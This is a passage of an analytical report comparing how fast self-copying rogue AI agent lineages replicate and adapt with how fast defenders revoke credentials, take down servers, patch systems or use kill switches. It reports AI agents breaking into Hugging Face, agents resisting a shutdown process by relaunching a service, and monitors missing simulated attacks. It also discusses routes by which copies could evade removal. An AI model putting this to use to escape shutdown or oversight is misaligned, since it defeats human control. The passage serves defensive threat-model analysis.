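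A lineage would find this hard to repeat because the agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5, which people reach through accounts that Anthropic can close, and the researchers gave them ready-made tools for running training jobs. All four agents also settled on the same source of training data within the first hour and tried few alternatives afterwards. Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, so running more copies may not help a lineage search much more widely for ways to adapt.

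Training a new model from scratch would take longest. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters generated the text used to train a blank model of the same design. After about two days on a rented GPU, costing $100 to $200, the new model had recovered roughly a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. Training on five times as much text would take 10 to 16 days, and it is unclear whether the new model would ever match its parent. The original developer used far more computing power than a hobbyist or small research group could afford.

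Hintze found much faster adaptation in tiny models built to do almost nothing except copy themselves. One line of them learned to play a simple block-catching game perfectly in 1.25 hours on one GPU. A model that small could not run a server or plan a recovery, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly a lineage that could do those things would adapt.

| Change | Measured time | Conditions | What the time leaves out |
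|---|---|---|---|
| Another machine | 54 minutes a copy, or about 33 hours a generation | Vulnerable targets, no defenders | Finding and paying for a new provider |
| Instructions or tools | None | – | – |
| Another open model | None, though probably under an hour to install | – | Choosing and testing the replacement |
| Fine-tuning | 10 hours, one skill | One GPU | Obtaining the GPU, and discovering which skill is missing |
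| Fine-tuning | 104 hours, general ability | 32 GPUs and about $12,000 | The same, plus access to a leading model |
| New model | About 2 days | One GPU, very small model | Matching the parent's ability |

### Copying is faster than adapting

A lineage can resume running by copying itself to a new server, but whatever exposed the first server may expose the next. Nobody tried to stop the agents in the Palisade and Toronto tests, so the tests contain no example of a lineage overcoming this problem. Guan and colleagues say that surviving copies could retake machines that defenders had cleaned, but nobody cleaned any machines during the experiments.

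To adapt, a lineage has to learn what stopped it and find a change that works. Hintze points out that a model which copies its own file perfectly cannot evolve, because every copy has the same weaknesses. When he let programs alter tiny models at random, the populations died out, stopped changing, or improved slightly and then stalled. A capable lineage would not depend on random changes, since it could reason about a failure and pass the lesson to its copies as written instructions. Its success in adapting would therefore depend on how well it could diagnose the failure.

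In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether agents could keep an online service available while an automatic process kept shutting down copies of it. The process also removed any new copies started in the same place, so the agent had to recognise this and set up the service separately. Of the 21 model versions tested, 18 copied themselves in at least some runs, but only 7 ever found the change that worked.

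Qwen2.5-72B copied itself in 80% of runs but never solved the problem. In one run it restored the service to nine copies, and when the number fell, it restored it to nine again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, solving the problem in 70% of runs. In one failed run, it found the solution but mistook the old service's continuing decline for a sign of failure and set up another service that it did not need.

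Liu and colleagues did not report times, and the models they tested date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Newer models would probably do better. In Palisade's test of breaking in and copying, the success rate of Anthropic's Opus models rose from 6% to 81% in the nine months between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. Their ability to diagnose failures may have improved more slowly or more quickly.

One of the training experiments by Rank and colleagues incidentally shows how long an agent took to recover from a setback. Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours but started a training job that would have needed almost 15. The job stopped after nearly six hours, with 38% complete. The agent then cut the training data by about 90% and had a working model within roughly three hours. Most of the lost time came before it noticed the problem, and the change was simple.

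That agent also had an error message and a clock. A lineage whose server went offline might see only that a copy had stopped answering. The host could have suspended the account, a payment could have failed, or the hardware could have broken, and each would call for a different response. Hosts in the EU must tell customers why they were restricted, but the owner of a hacked machine has no such duty to an intruder. OpenAI's agents got back online within about a day of a repair in July 2026, but the ones that did were probably new agents that had not experienced the loss.

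A lineage also can't tell whether a change has worked until it sees whether defenders remove it again. If defenders usually take ten days to act, a copy that survives for a week has learned very little. Defenders who act within an hour would give the lineage much quicker feedback, but it would lose another server with each failed change. The adaptation cycle therefore depends partly on how fast defenders act, and the simple formula *C*/(*C* + *A*) doesn't account for this.

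The formula does show when a lineage could keep running without adapting. Suppose it always had another suitable machine available and needed 54 minutes to copy itself there from a surviving backup. If defenders took ten days to remove it from each machine, it would be running 99.6% of the time, even if it made the same mistake on every one. If they took an hour, it would be running 53% of the time and would go through about a dozen machines a day.

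## Which countermeasures are faster than a rogue AI lineage, and which are slower?

Defenders are faster than a rogue AI lineage mainly where they control something it needs and have decided in advance to cut it off. Truffle Security's automatic check cancelled a leaked credential in 12 seconds, less than 1% of the time an AI agent needed to copy itself in the quickest test. Disconnecting servers, suspending domains and patching usually take days or weeks, and a lineage could make many copies in that time. A fast countermeasure can still fail if it reaches only some of the copies, and a slow one can work if it cuts off something they all need.

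### Countermeasures and copying times side by side

The table divides the time each countermeasure took by each of two copying times. One is 54 minutes, the average per copy in Palisade's test on easy targets. The other is 33 hours, the average per generation in the University of Toronto's test, including failed attempts. A result below 1 means defenders acted before a lineage working at that speed could have finished one copy.

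| Countermeasure | Time | Counted from | In 54-minute copies | In 33-hour generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic cancellation of a GitHub credential | 12 seconds | Upload | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 |
| AWS quarantine of a key, one 2023 test | 67 seconds | Upload | 0.02 | Under 0.01 |
| OpenAI's limit for pausing an agent | 30 minutes | Alert | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Last step of one Tether freeze | 44 minutes | Request visible on the blockchain | 0.8 | 0.02 |
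| First stablecoin freezes, Binance theft | About an hour | First withdrawal | 1.1 | 0.03 |
| OpenAI's first shutdowns, July 2026 | 5.6 hours | Alert | 6 | 0.2 |
| Axur's removal of a phishing site | 9.8 hours (median) | Undefined | 11 | 0.3 |
| Hugging Face's removal of the agents | 58 hours | First data taken | 64 | 1.7 |
| Suspension of a reported domain | Under 7 days (median) | Blocklisting | Under 187 | About 5 at most |
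| Patch on one machine | 9 days (median) | Detection | 240 | 6.5 |
| Life of a command server at Amazon | 14 days (estimated mean) | First sighting | 370 | 10 |
| Patch across an organisation | 43 days (median) | Detection | 1,150 | 31 |
| Second police action against StealC | 138 days | First action | 3,700 | 100 |
| Patch for Cisco's IOS XE | 232 days (median) | Disclosure | 6,200 | 170 |
| Action against Tycoon 2FA | 2 years 7 months | Start of the service | 25,000 | 690 |

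Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced the 30-minute limit after its agents broke into Hugging Face. When an AI monitor alerts the staff on duty, they must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The limit is a rule, not a measured response time, so actual responses could take longer.

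Some of the faster response times are short partly because the count starts late. OpenAI's time was 5.6 hours, but it is almost 12 days if counted from 8 July, when its agents got back online. That is long enough for about 310 copies and 8.5 generations.

The largest generation counts are extrapolations. Organisations take 43 days to patch a flaw, which would be enough for 31 generations, but the Toronto program never got beyond seven, and its network had only 33 machines. The figures are also counts of successive copies, so a lineage would be much larger if each copy made several others.

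The longer delays also leave time for slower kinds of adaptation. An agent could finish a ten-hour fine-tuning run 21 times in the nine days that a typical machine waits for a patch. It could instead finish two 104-hour runs, each as long as the one that produced a general assistant.

### How many copies defenders would have to remove

Once a lineage has several copies, defenders have to remove them faster than the remaining ones replace them. If each copy replicates at a constant daily rate *g* and is removed at a constant daily rate *r*, a lineage that starts with one copy has, on average, *e*^((*g* − *r*)*t*) copies after *t* days.

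The Toronto program started on one machine and reached an average of 20.4 others in seven days, so its growth rate *g* is ln(21.4)/7, or 0.44 a day, and the number of copies doubles about every 38 hours. Growth stops when the removal rate *r* equals *g*. Defenders would have to remove half of the copies every 38 hours, or about 35% a day, and the average copy would last 55 hours.

The next table applies this to several removal rates, two of them based on how long criminals' command servers last.

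| Removal rate | Time to remove half of existing copies | Effect on the lineage | Copies after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Doubles every 38 hours | 21 |
| Average life of 14 days (estimate for Amazon) | 9.7 days | Doubles every 45 hours | 13 |
| Median life of 5 days (Cobalt Strike servers) | 5 days | Doubles every 56 hours | 8 |
| 20% a day | 3.1 days | Doubles every 78 hours | 4.5 |
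| 35% a day | 38 hours | No growth | 1 |
| 50% a day | 1 day | Halves every 65 hours | 0.2 |

In early 2025, registrars and registries disabled about 20% of reported domains within a day and 55% within a week. The weekly figure works out at about 11% a day, so the 20% row matches their first day but not the full week. At a steady 20% a day, they would have disabled 79% within a week.

Even if defenders remove copies too slowly to stop growth, a small lineage can still die out by chance. If each copy multiplies and disappears at random, independently of the others, a lineage with one copy has a probability of *r*/*g* of dying out. At a removal rate of 20% a day, that is 51%. A lineage with ten copies dies out only if the descendants of all ten do, which has a probability of about 0.1%. Early action is therefore much more effective than the same effort a week later.

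These calculations assume constant rates and an endless supply of suitable machines, and the Toronto test had neither. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, and none ran antivirus software, an active firewall or the monitoring tools that companies normally install. A lineage on ordinary networks would probably spread more slowly, so defenders could stop it with a lower removal rate. Better models would speed up the spread, since Guan and colleagues found that most failed break-ins came from badly written attack code, and they expect newer models to write better code.

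Constant growth is the most doubtful assumption. The Toronto program spread at a steady rate at first and then slowed. If a lineage adds about 2.9 machines a day regardless of its size, any steady removal rate eventually stops its growth. The lineage would survive but level off at about 13 machines if defenders removed 20% a day, or at about 41 if machines lasted 14 days on average.

Because growth is linear, the first doubling takes about eight hours, while growing from 11 machines to 21 takes more than three days. Defenders would need to be quickest at the start, when they are least likely to know that the lineage exists.

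A lineage that gained a GPU with every new machine, instead of sharing a fixed number as the Toronto copies did, could come much closer to exponential growth.

### When the ratio misleads

Some countermeasures should be compared with the time an attacker needs to act, not the time an AI needs to copy itself. Tether's 44-minute delay is shorter than one copy takes, but the owner of the money can move it with a single transfer in that time. AWS took 67 seconds to quarantine a key, and an intruder took 80 seconds to try it.

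Coverage can matter more than speed. Suppose defenders remove a copy within a second on nine machines out of ten but never reach the tenth, and the copies cannot tell which machines are defended. Only one new copy in ten lasts, so the lineage doubles every 16 days instead of every 38 hours, but it keeps growing. Defenders who could reach every machine would stop the growth even if they took 38 hours to remove half of the copies.

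Real countermeasures miss many of their targets. AWS may never notice a key stolen from a server, and security products had flagged only about a quarter of DanaBot's command servers. If defenders also flagged only about a quarter of a lineage's copies, removing those copies instantly would lengthen its doubling time from 38 hours to about 51.

In 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days because many machines still lacked a patch for the flaw it used, which had been available for months. Guan and colleagues use this example to argue that even more machines would be unpatched if an AI worm exploited new flaws within days of their disclosure.

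Patching removes no copies, but it can slow the spread enough for other measures to work. Defenders who remove 20% of copies a day need to cut the number of new copies by about half to break even. Protecting half of the machines that a lineage could otherwise enter would be enough, even if removal got no faster. Patching a single flaw would not protect a machine, because the Toronto program looked for other weaknesses. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that such a worm might survive the loss of its original server, but dividing networks into separate parts, revoking credentials, isolating machines and patching would still interrupt its spread.

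A slow countermeasure can still stop a whole lineage if every copy depends on the same thing. In July 2026, OpenAI could stop its agents everywhere because they all relied on models running at OpenAI. The Toronto program had a similar weakness because only five of its 33 target machines were meant to have GPUs, and copies on the other 28 needed a model running elsewhere. Defenders who shut down those five machines and the one where the program started would have left every other copy without a model. The main experiment could not test this because it relied on the researchers' own GPUs. A lineage with hundreds of GPU machines would not have this weakness.

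According to Axios, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested in 2024 that AI chips should work only with a valid licence. This would deliberately create a dependence shared by every copy running on such chips. If licences lapsed after 30 days, all those copies would stop within a month, however many there were, and nobody would have to find them. That is slow, at almost 22 Toronto generations.

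Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, which would make a rule for new chips easier to enforce. The rule would not affect chips already in use, and the Toronto researchers used types of GPU that have shipped in the millions over the past four years. The think tank also says that current versions of the technology are not secure enough against deliberate tampering, and that all countries with access to advanced chips would have to cooperate.

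A fast countermeasure does little if the lineage can cheaply replace what it loses. For example, if a lineage has cheap spare domains, even suspending one within an hour would delay it only for as long as it takes to switch to the next. Servers with large GPUs are scarcer and more expensive, so removing them is likely to set the lineage back more, even if removal takes much longer.

### Recovery by human operators

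Nobody fought back in the copying tests, so the best evidence of adaptation under real pressure comes from people whose operations police had disrupted. They usually took much longer than 54 minutes to adapt.

The table uses three of their rebound intervals, measured up to the first sign of activity, as adaptation cycles in the simple case of a lineage that runs in one place at a time. It shows the share of time the lineage would be running if each server lasted seven or 14 days.

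| Adaptation cycle | Running, 14-day servers | Running, 7-day servers |
|---|---|---|
| 54 minutes (one copy) | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| 19 hours (DDoS-for-hire sites) | 95% | 90% |
| 2 weeks (Lumma) | 50% | 33% |
| 10 months (Emotet) | 4% | 2% |

Disconnecting servers twice as fast hardly affects a lineage that recovers in an hour, but it reduces running time by a third for one that needs two weeks. Whether faster abuse desks would help therefore depends mostly on how quickly the lineage adapts, which is less well measured than how quickly abuse desks act.

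Human recovery times are a rough guide and could mislead in either direction. Some criminals give up or wait for attention to fade, which a lineage might not do. But many had money, contacts and years of experience in finding a new host, which a lineage might have to acquire after its first loss.

### Could defenders find hidden copies?

In its 2024 threat model, METR judged that if a lineage were spread over many small, hidden clusters of computers, shutting down most of the clusters would probably be impractical.

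Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting advanced AI development, gives technical reasons to think METR is right. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but running it takes only a few. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy of a model is gone, so defenders might never know when their countermeasure cycle had ended.

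The evidence on botnets partly supports METR's view. Investigators needed about nine years to dismantle Sality, which had no central server to seize, but they succeeded. They also took down DanaBot, although security products had missed most of its command servers.

A rogue AI lineage that stays hidden could be nearly impossible to remove and still lack the money to grow, which an estimate of the difficulty of shutdown can miss. A cluster needs electricity, hardware and usually rent. A lineage that steals money to pay for them creates victims who may report it, while one that takes only legal work has to find customers and get past identity checks.

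Barnett says that some self-copying systems might spread widely without being able to cause large-scale harm. He also points out that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which governments could monitor. Monitoring them would not reveal a small cluster elsewhere, but it would limit how much computing power a lineage could gather unnoticed.

### RAND's options of last resort

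A report from the American research organisation RAND, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), examined three options that the US might carry out alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread worldwide and threatened humanity. It found that none was likely to be reliable.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. A building with metal walls and no windows would weaken the pulse tenfold, and data centres may be better protected than the hospitals and power grids around them. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that other measures,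 such as cutting off a data centre's power, would probably be better where defenders can identify specific targets.

Another option is to shut down the internet by taking the root servers at the top of the domain name system offline. Twelve organisations run these servers, and nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the US. If all the root servers went offline, most name lookups would probably fail after about a day, once other servers' copies of the root records had expired. That is less than one Toronto generation, so this would be fast enough. But an AI could store numerical internet addresses and do without names, while most people could not.

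Disrupting the routes between networks would be harder to get around, but it would require simultaneous control of nearly all the companies that run the internet's main networks, many of them outside the US. Physically disconnecting the internet would be even harder to carry out, because more than 1,500 exchange points link networks to each other. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest, along with important groups of undersea cables, could disrupt most traffic, but data would still get through by other routes. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to hunt down its copies without the internet.

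The third option is to release software that either spreads and uses up the computing power the rogue AI needs, or searches for copies of the AI and deletes them. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but calls them highly speculative. A program capable of beating the AI might need similar independence, and its makers could lose control of it too. The program's main advantage would be access to whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to rely on stolen machines.

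Vermeer's pessimism applies to an extreme case, in which an AI can operate without human maintenance and has already spread around the world or is about to. He leaves out local measures and anything countries had agreed in advance, although he expects both to be important. His paper is therefore weak evidence about a lineage with a few dozen rented servers, which hosting companies and the police would deal with. It is stronger evidence that waiting until a lineage had spread worldwide would leave no good choices.

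### Plans for managing an incident

Gruetzemacher, whose 2026 framework covers what to do after a loss of control, is more hopeful about preparation. He peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper and draws on it, so their assessments are not independent.

For accidents, such as AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt stock trading in a crash. If a circuit-breaker itself fails, it should disconnect the system. For an AI that works against its defenders, he proposes increasingly severe steps. Officials would first isolate particular systems, then shut down networks and computing centres, and cut power only to prevent the worst outcomes. They would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

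Under this division, defenders use the slower procedure against the opponent that adapts. A circuit-breaker could act in seconds, but each step against a hostile AI needs someone's permission, and the most drastic steps require a level of certainty that Gruetzemacher doubts anyone could reach quickly. He allows automatic cut-offs against hostile systems only in extreme circumstances. He is right to be cautious, since a false alarm that cut off a country's electricity could kill people. Disconnecting a single rented server does far less damage, so defenders could automate that step without knowing whether they faced an accident or an adversary. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff similarly pause the agent first and can investigate its motives later.

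Automatic responses also depend on an alert. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, running each through ten trials. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. Anthropic also says that the monitoring caught 50% of malicious behaviour, but these results imply an average of between 23% and 47%, so the 50% figure cannot be the average over the same trials. The attacks were designed to be difficult, so ordinary misbehaviour may be easier to catch. But if half of a lineage's actions set off no alarm, cutting the response time from 30 minutes to one would not help stop those actions.

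Commercial off-switches have a similar gap. MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sells one that lets an operator stop a single request, an agent or a whole company's account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for credentials the operator controls, but the switch could not stop a lineage using stolen keys on somebody else's servers.

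Containing a hostile AI may also be easier than eliminating it. Gruetzemacher warns that the AI could leave dormant copies that restart when defenders relax. The surest remedy he identifies is to maintain containment indefinitely or replace the affected equipment, which he thinks is unlikely short of a near-existential disaster. Removing a small lineage would be easier, because a host can wipe or scrap a few machines without disturbing its other customers.

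Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework does not explain how defenders would tell an accident from an attack. It also barely discusses international cooperation, although he thinks no country could manage a widely distributed incident without either cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. Many joint botnet takedowns took police years to organise. If governments had to negotiate their first agreement during an incident, negotiating would probably take longer than any of the technical steps they were trying to coordinate.
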